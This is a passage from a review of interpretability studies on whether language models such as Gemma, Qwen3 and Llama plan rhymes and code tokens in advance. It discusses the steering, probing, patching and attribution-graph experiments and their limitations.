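Some of the restored words will belong to the right family by luck. To estimate how many, Maar and colleagues count how often the restored word falls into each of the other nine families and take the average. Suppose that, for lines written to rhyme with "night", the restored word ends in -ight 30% of the time and belongs to any of the other nine families 18% of the time. The chance level for these lines would be 18/9 = 2%, and luck would not explain the remaining 28 percentage points.

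One might worry that -ight and -ee contain many common words and would score well in any case. That is true of each taken alone, but it cancels out over the whole set. Let f₁ to f₁₀ be the rates at which the ten families turn up as endings when the line has nothing to do with the intended rhyme. The average score for the intended family is then (f₁ + … + f₁₀)/10. Each family also counts towards the chance level of the nine others, so the average chance level is

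(9f₁ + … + 9f₁₀)/90 = (f₁ + … + f₁₀)/10

The two are equal, so a model without backward planning gains nothing overall from the common rhymes.

All the models, including the smallest, scored above chance, which is the study's broadest evidence for backward planning. The Qwen3 results are somewhat at odds with those of Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in that series.

The subject of the poem could raise the score even without any plan for the rhyme. A first line that ends in "boat" is probably about water, and a second line about waves may well end in "float" because boats float. A model would often restore "float" even with the first line deleted, because the rest of the second line is still about the same subject.

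Steering provides a check on this. If the first line still ends in "boat" but the vector pushes towards -ird, the subject of the first line wouldn't lead the model to write a line that sets up "heard" or "word". Maar and colleagues also ran the regeneration test on steered lines, counting words from the target family. The rates were close to those for unsteered lines. In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme families that the model restored often without steering were also the ones it restored often with steering.

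The check isn't perfect, because the vector may also carry some subject matter. Lines that end in "bird" tend to be about birds, and an average over -ird lines will retain some of that. Spreading the training lines over many end words reduces the problem but probably does not remove it. Subject matter still seems unlikely to explain the whole effect across 20 pairs, since most of these rhyme families, such as "sip", "ship" and "trip", have no common theme.

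Stock phrases are a more serious difficulty. Anyone who reads "through day and" will supply "night", with or without the first line, so a line that ends in such a phrase will pass the regeneration test easily. If the model used the phrase equally often after every first line, this would not raise the score above chance, because "night" would turn up just as often where the intended rhyme was -oat. But the model might write most of the line without a plan, then, two or three words before the end, look back for the rhyme sound and choose "day and night" because it fits. The rhyme would then have influenced the words before it, which counts as backward planning on the definition used here. The test would not distinguish this three-word plan from one that had shaped the line from the start. Deleting the last three or four words instead of one would be a harder test.

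Some of the lines in the paper's appendix look as if the model had no plan. After a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, a testament to stick". When the team steered it towards words like "core", this time with a vector built from a probe's weights, one of its lines was "And stood for years, a testament to yore". Almost any noun can follow "a testament to", so the same words served for both rhymes. "Stick" makes little sense there and seems to be in the line only because it rhymes. Without the first line, a model would be more likely to end the phrase with "time", and the test would count that as a failure.

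However, a model that had a plan could still get a low score. The line that leads to "a golden light" could also end in "glow", so a model that had planned "light" could restore "glow" and get no credit.

### Earlier words

The regeneration test evaluates only the finished line. To see where in the line steering starts to matter, Maar and colleagues compare the model's predictions with and without the vector at every token of the second line. They give both versions the line that the model wrote without steering, because different preceding words would by themselves change the predictions.

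The simplest measure is the share of tokens at which the most likely next word changes. It misses cases where the favourite stays the same but the probabilities shift a great deal, and it counts cases where two nearly equal candidates merely swap places. The second measure therefore uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

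D = Σ P(w) · ln(P(w)/Q(w))

Here P(w) is the probability of the word w without steering, Q(w) is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers count the tokens at which D is greater than 1. If there were only two possible words and steering changed their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, D would be about 1.76 and the token would count. With a reversal from 80% and 20%, D would be about 0.83 and the token would not count. For both measures, they also record how far the first such change is from the end of the line.

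In an example from Gemma 3 27B, steered from -ee to -ight, the second line begins with "Now". The most likely next word right after "Now" changes from "it" to "all", although D is still below 1. At a comma later in the line, the most likely next word changes again and D exceeds 1. The new rhyme therefore has a detectable but weak influence near the start of the line.

These shares include the last word, so in a line of ten tokens, a vector that affected only the rhyme word would still give a share of 10%. Only the amount above that is a sign of backward planning. Gemma 2's base models also had unusually high divergences but did not do unusually well on the other measures. The paper suggests that the fixed threshold of 1 may suit some models better than others.

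For four couplets in Gemma 2 9B, the paper gives the size of the shift caused by steering at the line break, measured where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. Each figure in the table is the logit of the first word of the steered ending minus the logit of the first word of the unsteered ending.

| First line ends in | Unsteered ending | Steered ending | Difference without steering | Difference with steering |
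|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 3.39 |
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 5.48 |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 |

Raising e to the power of a logit difference gives the odds between the two words. Without steering, "where" was about two million times as likely as "bathed" to follow "Soaring above". With steering, "bathed" was about 30 times as likely as "where". The rhyme word is still several words away at that point, so the vector must have affected more than the choice of ending.

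These are large effects, but the researchers had picked positions around the middle of the line where they already knew that steering strongly changed the predictions. The couplets also show that a plan can affect only the last few words before the rhyme. In "sun and rain" the change comes two words before the rhyme, and in "quite sick" only one. Most of the line about the brick house, "And stood for years, enduring", is the same for both endings.

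### Size, instruction tuning and the prompt

Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions. Scores on the planning measures mostly followed the same pattern, but the point at which steering first changed the predictions differed much less between small and large models. Larger models also needed less training data for steering. In the Gemma 3 series, a few training lines, or even a single pair, were enough to steer the most capable models, and more examples mainly helped the weaker ones.

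Larger models did not always rhyme better than smaller ones from other series. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed better than the base versions of the Llama and Qwen models, and slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters. Differences in how the models divide words into tokens might explain part of this. About 70% of the rhyme words are single tokens in the Gemma series, compared with 51% in Llama and Qwen3, and a model may learn the sound of a word more easily when it is a single token. But when Maar and colleagues kept only test lines whose last word is a single token in every model, the results barely changed. Tokens also can't explain the effects of size and instruction tuning within a series, because all the models in a series use the same ones.

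The same comparison helps with the objection that the vector might simply swap one piece of spelling for another, which could happen if all words in a rhyme family ended in the same token. In Gemma 2, most words that rhyme with "rare" are single tokens, and those that it splits, such as "fla-ir" and "g-lare", do not generally share their last token.

Maar and colleagues suggest that the training that turns a base model into an assistant may strengthen planning. It could also just make the model better at recognising that it should write a rhyme. Their prompts put the label "A rhyming couplet:" before the first line but contain no example of a rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four base models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters, which never rhymed on a bare prompt but rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt included rhyming lines. If a base model treats the label as a heading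 and continues with unrhymed verse, the steering vector has no rhyme to redirect. This may partly explain the poor results for the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Instruction-tuned models also tend to write more predictable text, which could raise their regeneration scores. If a line makes "light" only slightly more likely than other words, a model that spreads its probability over many words will restore "light" occasionally, while one that nearly always picks the most likely word will restore it almost every time. The rhyme might have influenced both models' lines equally, even though the first model would score lower.

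All the planning measures rise and fall with the rate of correct rhymes, so it is hard to tell how much of a larger model's gain is in planning and how much is in rhyming. When the researchers kept only the prompts on which a model rhymed reliably, the measures agreed less with one another. In particular, an earlier effect on the line was not associated with better rhymes. Sometimes the rhyme word came before the line would naturally have ended.

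### Choosing between "light" and "night"

The experiments on rhyme families don't show whether these models ever plan a particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit". Maar and colleagues tested this with "light" and "night". Because the two words rhyme, a vector for the sound alone would not favour either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets ending in each word, with first lines meant to strongly suggest that ending. The team had the models complete every first line 500 times and kept only the first lines that led to the intended word at least 80% of the time. A handful remained for each word, and the team used these to compute a vector at the line break.

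They then steered a new first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". The vector changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Both effects are smaller than those of the same method on whole rhyme families. They think that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models, and that the same technique might work better on a model such as Claude Haiku.

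The difference between the two Gemma models fits that idea, but the comparison covers only one first line, two words and two models from different series. The vector also came from far fewer examples than the 85 lines per family in the main experiment, and a noisier vector would steer less well even if the model had a plan. In these open models, there is much better evidence that the sound of a coming rhyme shapes the line than that the word itself does.

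## Where the rhyme is stored and how it is carried forward

When a model writes the last word of the second line, it could get the rhyme sound directly from the last word of the first line, or from a copy it stored at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for both routes in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 series, ranging from 0.6B to 70B parameters. They used probes to find the positions that contain information about the coming rhyme, then replaced the activations at those positions to see whether the rhyme changed.

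### Probes on ordinary text and on couplets

Ma and Rui first tested whether probes could predict words far ahead in any text, because if they could, finding a coming rhyme would mean little. They had models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of varied text, and trained linear probes on 1,000 of them to predict the token k places ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

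For the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, 1,000 for training and 200 for validation. Ma and Rui removed the second line of each couplet and had each model write its own, always taking the most likely token. The probes had to predict the last word of the model's line, which came an average of 8 tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break did far better than the probes on ordinary text at the same distance.

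This comparison somewhat favours the planning explanation, because the first line already narrows down the rhyme. A probe only has to detect "fright" to predict "night" or "light", whereas ordinary text rarely constrains the eighth token so tightly. A stricter baseline would be a table of the rhymes the model most often uses for each word that ends a first line. If the probe did no better than this table, it might have detected only the word that ended the first line.

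Probes at the rhyme word (the last word of the first line) and at the line break did much better than probes at the tokens the model wrote afterwards. At the rhyme word, accuracy peaks in the early layers and then declines, as expected if the accuracy comes from the identity of the word itself.

For each model, Ma and Rui then measured the gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line, at the layer where it was largest. In Gemma 3, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to 8B, the confidence interval included zero, and only the largest model of each series had a clearly positive gap. Choosing the layer with the largest gap inflates these figures somewhat, so the smallest gaps may be unreliable, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.38.

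### Replacing the rhyme word and the line break

The patching experiments use five pairs of first lines. The lines in a pair differ only in their last word, as in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The other pairs end in doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The two words in each pair are close in meaning, so a change of subject is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme.

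Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt and replaced the activation at one position and layer with the one from the "fear" run. They then counted how often the second line ended in a rhyme for "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". They drew 20 lines for each pair, so the rate for each layer and position is calculated from 100 lines. The printed prompts include the first few words of the second line, here "and hoped that", so the patch could not change them.

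In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the rhyme word was highly effective in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the line break began to work at the same depth and reached its highest rate, 0.63, at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the rhyme word remained effective throughout, and replacing the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

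The handoff makes sense if the line break receives the rhyme from the rhyme word around layer 30. A patch to the rhyme word at layer 10 comes before this, so the line break receives the new rhyme. The same patch at layer 35 comes too late, because the line break already holds the old rhyme. A patch to the line break at layer 10 fails because it comes too early, before the old rhyme arrives from the unpatched rhyme word.

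The peak of 0.63 has a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. Ma and Rui computed the interval by resampling the five pairs, because lines from the same pair are not independent. The rates for single pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. With so few pairs, even the 95% interval may be too narrow.

A larger steering experiment reduces the concern about the small number of pairs. Ma and Rui averaged activations over 100 first lines for each of ten rhyme schemes and tested the resulting vectors on held-out lines. Steering at the line break of Gemma 3 27B produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40, but the effect stayed at noise level in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The rates in Gemma are higher than with patching, perhaps because the vectors were 1.5 times as long as the average difference between the two rhymes. We can therefore be fairly confident about the handoff, but less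 confident about how often a natural activation at the line break would redirect the rhyme.

Ma and Rui also replaced the activations at one position in all layers at once. The table shows, for nine of the models, the percentage of lines that then ended in the other prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
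| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 12B illustrates that a probe can find information that does not control the output. Its probe gap was clearly positive, yet replacing the line break redirected none of 100 lines. The 7% of lines counted as redirected for Qwen3 0.6B probably ended in the right sound by chance, since replacing the rhyme word itself redirected only 1%.

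A model that reads both the line break and the rhyme word might follow the rhyme word when they disagree, so a zero result at the line break does not prove that the model never reads the line break. One could test this by blocking attention from the second line to the rhyme word and checking whether the model still rhymes.

Two controls make it unlikely that the patches worked just by disturbing the network. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the rhyme word with zeros in one control, and with an activation from an unrelated sentence about warm weather in the other. Neither produced the target rhyme more than occasionally. They ran these controls only at the rhyme word, but a general disturbance at the line break would also be unlikely to produce one particular rhyme. Replacing the activation at the comma just before the line break had almost no effect in Gemma 3 27B.

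Model size does not explain which models rely on the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer effectively at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, which is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. Tokenization does not fully explain the difference either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma 3 models keep them separate, but the smaller Gemma 3 models still show no handoff.

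Tests on still smaller models fit this pattern. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported reproducing Claude's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A July 2026 revision corrects that claim. Interventions changed the rhyme at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, but not at the line break.

In the later study of four small models, Jacopin replaced the line break's activations at every layer with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The models could use information at the line break, since injecting a word's feature there made the new line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later stayed the same.

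### Five heads that write to the line break

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word, and replaced the outputs of the top k heads together.

Three heads direct at least 95% of their attention at the rhyme word, but replacing all three hardly changed the rhyme. Replacing the top five (heads 4 and 5 in layer 30 and heads 14, 15 and 29 in layer 28) changed it 46% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that several heads carry the same information, so the old rhyme persists when only some of them are replaced.

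In this test, each head received the output it had produced in the full "fear" run. Other positions also differ in that run, so a head could have picked up some of its information elsewhere. Two-stage path patching isolates the route from the rhyme word:

1. Run the "fright" prompt, replace only the activation at the rhyme word with the one from "fear", and save what the chosen heads write at the line break.
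2. Run the "fright" prompt again with the rhyme word unchanged, and insert the saved outputs at the line break.

Any new rhyme in the second run must come from information that the chosen heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break. With the five heads, 57% of the lines ended in the new rhyme. Replacing everything at the line break at the best single layer had given 63%, so the five heads recovered about 90% of that effect. Random sets of heads recovered none of it.

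It is less certain that the group has five heads than that a small group exists. The rate varied between 44% and 57% for sets of five to nine heads and fell to 32% for fifteen, and all these figures come from the same five pairs. The interval for the recovered share extends past 100%. Ranking heads by attention could also miss one that attends only weakly to the rhyme word but passes on a strong signal.

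### Two heads that read the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B

Path patching shows how the rhyme gets to the line break, but the model still has to retrieve it when writing the second line. Maar and colleagues studied this step in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and looked for attention heads that respond to the direction of the steering vector. Head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31 stood out.

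To measure their importance, the researchers left the model unsteered but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. They did this at the token where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. In the couplet about a bird's wing, steering had raised the logit difference between "bathed" and "where" from −14.5 to 3.39. Changing only the two heads gave 2.06, so they recovered

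(2.06 + 14.5) / (3.39 + 14.5) ≈ 0.93

of the steering effect. The figures for the other three couplets were 89%, 66% and 59%. In the couplet with 66%, the model would still have preferred the original ending, because the difference rose only from −4.94 to −1.07.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they contribute much to the prediction only at some tokens, usually near the end of the line. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the information from these heads into predictions of particular words. Changing the outputs of these MLPs reproduced almost all of the steering effect.

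Because the heads read both positions, steering at the line break leaves the original rhyme available at the last word. Maar and colleagues think this is why steering at the line break works slightly less well than steering at the last word. They tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to one or both positions. The model still rhymed well and its lines still led up to the rhyme when only one position was blocked, but it did poorly when both were. The lines pointed most clearly to the intended rhyme when both positions were available. Presumably they blocked attention only from the second line, since otherwise the line break could not have received the rhyme from the last word.

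Ma and Rui acknowledge that the activation they patched in could influence the rhyme even if the model normally ignores the line break. But when Maar and colleagues blocked the last word, they inserted nothing at the line break, and its natural activation was enough for the model to rhyme. Gemma 3 27B can therefore use the line break as a source for the rhyme, though it does not have to.

There is less evidence for smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin singles out head 5 in layer 21, whose attention changed most when an intervention redirected the rhyme. But the change was only 0.046, and a change in attention does not show what information the head carries.

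### A stored cue or a plan

Patching, like steering at the last word, might change only the cue, which is the sound that the second line has to match. It could do this even in a model that has no plan for the line.

This objection seems right for patches at the rhyme word. In the first layers, the activation at that word still mostly represents the word itself, so replacing it is close to editing the prompt. Ma and Rui's printed examples of successful patches come from layers 0 to 10. Their controls do not rule out the objection, because the new rhyme would depend on the new word even if the objection were right.

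Nainani and colleagues handle a similar ambiguity by labeling a case "can't say" if the supposed goal token already appears in the prompt. A feature for that token may only reflect attention to the earlier text. In a couplet, the final word is usually new, but its rhyme sound is always in the prompt.

The handoff in Gemma 3 27B does not settle the matter either. Ma and Rui would have gotten the same results if the five heads copied the sound of "fear" to the line break and the model retrieved it just before the last word. They counted only the final rhymes and did not measure whether the words before them had changed.

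The result of Ma and Rui's MLP test even fits a copied cue somewhat better than a chosen word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the rhyme sound activate features for whole words at the line break. If MLPs at Gemma's line break did something similar, we might expect replacing their outputs to redirect some lines, but it redirected none out of 100. The test is not conclusive, because Ma and Rui replaced only selected MLPs and the attention heads were still supplying the old sound.

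In Gemma 2 9B, the feature for words that rhyme with "night", which Maar and colleagues also used for steering, responds both to those words and to the line break after a first line that ends in one. In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, it did not respond to the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme was due. This is some evidence that the copying is more than a habit of recording whatever word came last. The feature seems to mark the sound that the next line should end with, though it does not identify the word. Maar and colleagues found a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, but it did not respond to line breaks in this way.

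The best answer to the objection comes from words before the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues changed the two heads in Gemma 2 9B, the model became more likely to write "bathed" than "where", although neither word had to rhyme with anything. The rhyme information already influenced the line several words before its end. In the blocking experiment, Gemma 3 27B could also write lines that led up to the intended rhyme using the line break alone. Even if the line break stores only a sound, these models use that sound to prepare for the ending, which is a form of backward planning.

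A separate question is whether the plan specifies a particular word or only a sound. A stored sound alone cannot explain Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit", because the two words rhyme. The switch to "mouse" and "house" that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced in Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence for a stored word, because those two words rhyme with each other and a stored sound could account for both. Steering Gemma 3 27B between "light" and "night" partly worked, which suggests that the line break may also hold something about the word, but the vector may have carried the subject matter of the first lines used to make it.

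Part of the disagreement comes from how Maar and colleagues define forward planning. The sound of "fright" is also a property of "night", so a model that has only read "fright" nearly meets their definition. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the second line's rhyme continues to depend on the first line's rhyme word, so patching that word cannot show whether the model uses it early enough to affect the words before the second rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 usually uses it only near the end of the second line.

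## Models that find the rhyme late: Qwen-3 and Gemma-2-2B

Hanna and Ameisen reached this conclusion by tracing how Qwen-3 models write the second line of a couplet. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models could not recall published couplets. Five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, then completed each couplet with their written reasoning switched off, choosing the most likely token at each step.

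The researchers looked up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and counted a rhyme if the vowels and final consonants matched. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, and the smallest models failed much more often. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit," while the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing." Some misses were near-rhymes such as "craze" and "page," which share only a vowel. Counting these raises the 14B model's rate to about 80%.

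### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen built an attribution graph backwards from the rhyme word for up to 100 rhyming couplets per model. One couplet completed by the 14B model reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, it activates features that usually respond a few tokens before a line of poetry ends. These lead the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where a second group of features marks a line ending and a third represents the sound "-ayed". Attention carries the sound into the second line, where the rhyme features stay active until the model writes "laid".

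"The shadows laid" is slightly ungrammatical, since shadows lie or lay. The last word fits the rhyme better than it fits the sentence, as we would expect if the model had started the clause without planning its ending.

The graph holds attention fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to the first line at that point. The proposed explanation is that features near the end of the second line shape the query, and end-of-line features in the first line shape the matching key. Hanna and Ameisen tested both parts of this explanation. They classed a feature as end-of-line if seven of its ten strongest activations came immediately before a token with a line break, and as near-end if they came two to four tokens before one.

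The researchers first multiplied the end-of-line features on the last word of the first line by −5. In every model above 0.6B, the share of second lines that rhymed fell below 20%, from 100% before, because they used only couplets that the model had rhymed. The new lines were still fluent, so the change seems to have removed the marker the model needed to find the rhyme, but not to have harmed its writing in general. Multiplying the near-end features by −5 throughout the second line also pushed rhyming below 20%. When the researchers instead multiplied them by 5 near the start of the line, the models rhymed more than two tokens early. Some then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

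In a further experiment, the researchers changed only attention. In each model, they found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the near-end features. They then redirected that attention to the first token of the prompt, where heads often attend when they have no information to move. Rhyming fell well below 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. The five heads therefore carry part of the rhyme information, and either other heads carry the rest or the near-end features have some further role.

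This circuit would also explain why Ma and Rui could redirect the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models by patching the last word of the first line but not by patching the line break. If the model gets the sound directly from that word when it produces the rhyme, changing a copy of the sound at the line break would have little effect.

### A new rhyme after the old words

A model that looks back halfway through a line could still use the rest of it to prepare for the rhyme. To find out whether Qwen-3 does, Hanna and Ameisen needed to steer it toward a different rhyme sound. Qwen-3 has no single feature for "-ayed". It has one set of features for the vowel and another for the final "d", and their strongest activations are often on fragments of words with irregular spellings. The researchers therefore selected a feature only if the ten tokens that activate it most were all shorter than five characters,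 no token appeared more than five times, and at least seven started with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. The selected features were mostly genuine, but the rule missed many others, so some of the old sound probably remained after steering.

At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme at 7 times their usual strength. In the larger models, 8B and 14B, the second line then ended in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. That is not far below the 14B model's normal rate of 60%, but the comparison makes the steering look slightly more effective than it was, because the researchers steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed.

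Hanna and Ameisen take this as evidence of forward planning. Their interpretation is open to the objection about stored cues, because the steered features belong to the word the second line has to rhyme with.

Their test of backward planning gets around this problem. For each couplet, they took the original second line and the one the model wrote under steering, and removed the last word from both. They then had the model complete each line, with the first line in place and the steering still on. Suppose they steer the couplet about fury towards "-ight", and the model writes "Hope flickers softly through the night". If the words "Hope flickers softly through the" help set up the new rhyme, the model should reach an "-ight" word more often from them than from the original "Hope flickers where the shadows". In the experiment, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both lines.

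They also had the model complete both lines without steering, to see how often it returned to the original rhyme. It did so nearly 100% of the time from the original line and about 60% of the time from the steered line. This gap is weak evidence that steering had produced words less suited to the original rhyme. The figure for the original line had to be close to 100%, because the researchers had selected couplets that the model had rhymed and were giving it the same words again, and almost any change to the line would have lowered it. The 60% is no worse than the models' normal rhyming rates, so a line steered toward a different rhyme did not seem to make the original rhyme much harder to reach.

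Some evidence suggests that the larger Qwen-3 models do plan ahead. The researchers counted how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before they first differed. For comparison, they had the model write unsteered lines by sampling words in proportion to their probability. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering changed the line no earlier than sampling did. In the 8B and 14B models, it changed the line earlier, even when the model always took the most likely token. The backward-planning test results for these two models also slightly favor planning.

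The injected rhyme sound therefore affects words before the last one in the larger models, but this could happen without any planning. Features at seven times their usual strength might favour words containing the same sound anywhere in the line, or simply disrupt the model enough that it writes a different line. Steering random features equally hard would help to separate these possibilities. Hanna and Ameisen report such a control for their grammar tasks but not for the couplets.

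### "In the night"

In most of the 14B model's couplets, the graph shows only features for a rhyme sound in the second line. In a few, it also shows features for a particular word that are active before the model writes it. One couplet ends with "in the night", and a feature the researchers label "say night" contributes to the phrase. Hanna and Ameisen call such features candidates for local planning, which means planning a short phrase at the end of a line.

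They tested the candidates in prose, where no rhyme was expected. They had each model continue fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from simple children's stories while multiplying the features for one word by 3, 5 or 7. Without steering, one story continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the features for "night" amplified, it continued "She saw a cat in the night". Features for "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream".

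The researchers counted an output as a clear success only if it contained the word, stayed coherent up to that point, and showed that the model had changed the preceding words to suit it. A program checked the first condition. A Claude model judged the second, agreeing with the researchers on 80% of a sample of 100. The researchers judged the third themselves on 100 outputs per model. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only about 10% of outputs. When the researchers amplified a feature too strongly, the model inserted the word where it didn't fit or wrote only that word.

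Of the successes, "recurring dream" is more convincing than "in the night". Thousands of nouns can follow "in the", so a model could write those two words before choosing "night". Far fewer can follow "recurring", so a model that writes it in a children's story is probably already planning to write "dream". Neither example shows how often the features affect the preceding words when nobody amplifies them, and the features appear in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen describe their uncertainty as rather high, and suspect that the features work by promoting short phrases that end in the rhyming word.

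They also suggest why a model might learn to look back for a rhyme before it learns to prepare for one. Preparing requires a separate skill for each kind of ending, since the words that lead up to "dream" don't help with "night". Also, during ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a human text from the correct preceding words. If it fails to predict "recurring", the text still contains "recurring", and "dream" is then easy to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own poor set-ups, so this training may do more to discourage them. The couplet experiments don't test this explanation.

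### Planning and improvising in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues looked for plans with a different procedure, meant to classify any text from any model without fixing in advance how far ahead the plan should reach. It uses sparse autoencoder features and two criteria, which they call future-token encoding and precursor influence.

A feature meets the first criterion if it points towards a word that the model will write later. Multiplying the feature's direction by W_U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the later word has to be among the top ten. To test the second criterion, the researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the activation and let the model continue. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word no longer appears in the output.

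If a feature meets both criteria, they call the case planning. If it points to the later word but has an effect only immediately before that word, they call it improvisation. They use "can't say" when the word is already in the prompt or when the push turns the output into nonsense.

Testing everything would take far too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, which for a text of 100 tokens gives about 43 million combinations. (The paper's own figure of 4.2 million seems to be a slip.) The procedure narrows them down in four steps:

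1. For the next token, find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction when all others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
2. Keep those that point to a later word, and group those that share a layer, a position and a word. A group has about 50 members.
3. Push against a whole group at once, at several strengths, and check for precursor influence.
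4. In the groups that pass, search backwards for the earliest position at which the effect appears.

The researchers then check whether the remaining features matter only just before the word, which would count as improvisation.

Given the carrot line from the Claude experiment, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues ran the procedure at each token leading up to the rhyme and found no feature that met both criteria. The features behind "habit" fell into two groups, one responding to fragments of sound such as "et" and the other to expressions of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". Features that point to "habit" itself had an effect only at the last token. The line also reads as though the rhyme was chosen late, because "A tasty treat, a crunchy" describes a carrot and "habit" is a surprising word to follow it.

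This result covers only one couplet. The first criterion is strict because it requires a feature for the word "habit", so a model that carried forward only the rhyme sound would count as having no plan. The autoencoders also describe only MLP outputs, and Google trained them on the base version of the model.

The "habit" features mattered only at the last token, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any feature that promotes a word tends to have its greatest effect there, whether or not the model planned the word. Jacopin injected ten random features into Gemma-2-2B, one at a time and at every position of a poem, and each raised the probability of the word it most promotes at the token immediately before that word was due. Jacopin's search for rhyme features earlier in the poem provides better evidence. Among all active features in Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest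 Qwen-3 models, those pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of a line.

Nainani and colleagues found more signs of planning in computer code. They used MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises, and took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned model solved. Their procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one exercise, which asked for the largest number that could be formed from a list of digits, the model began with "digits.sort()". A feature pointing to "sort" was already active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers steered the model away from this feature, it began with "max_num = 0" instead, and the program failed its tests. The model seems to have written "digits" in order to sort them, which would be backward planning over two tokens.

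The criteria may be too easy to meet in code, though. Changing the first token of a program often changes much of what follows, so any particular later word is likely to disappear. A strong push in an arbitrary direction might have the same effect, and the paper reports no control with random features. One exercise asks for a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the correct formula contains "(n + 2)". Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for this "2" back to a feature at the word "find". But attention runs only backwards, so the activation at "find" can't contain anything about tetrahedral numbers, which the model had not yet read, and the feature there can't be a plan for this formula. The count of 13 may therefore be too high, although some of the 36 unclassified exercises may involve plans that the procedure missed.

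The researchers then gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24, all six would have been planning exercises about 1% of the time. But the planning exercises may be harder. In the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had features pointing both to "2" and to a minus sign that leads to a wrong formula, and it gave the right formula once the researchers suppressed the minus sign. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

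### Two tests of backward planning

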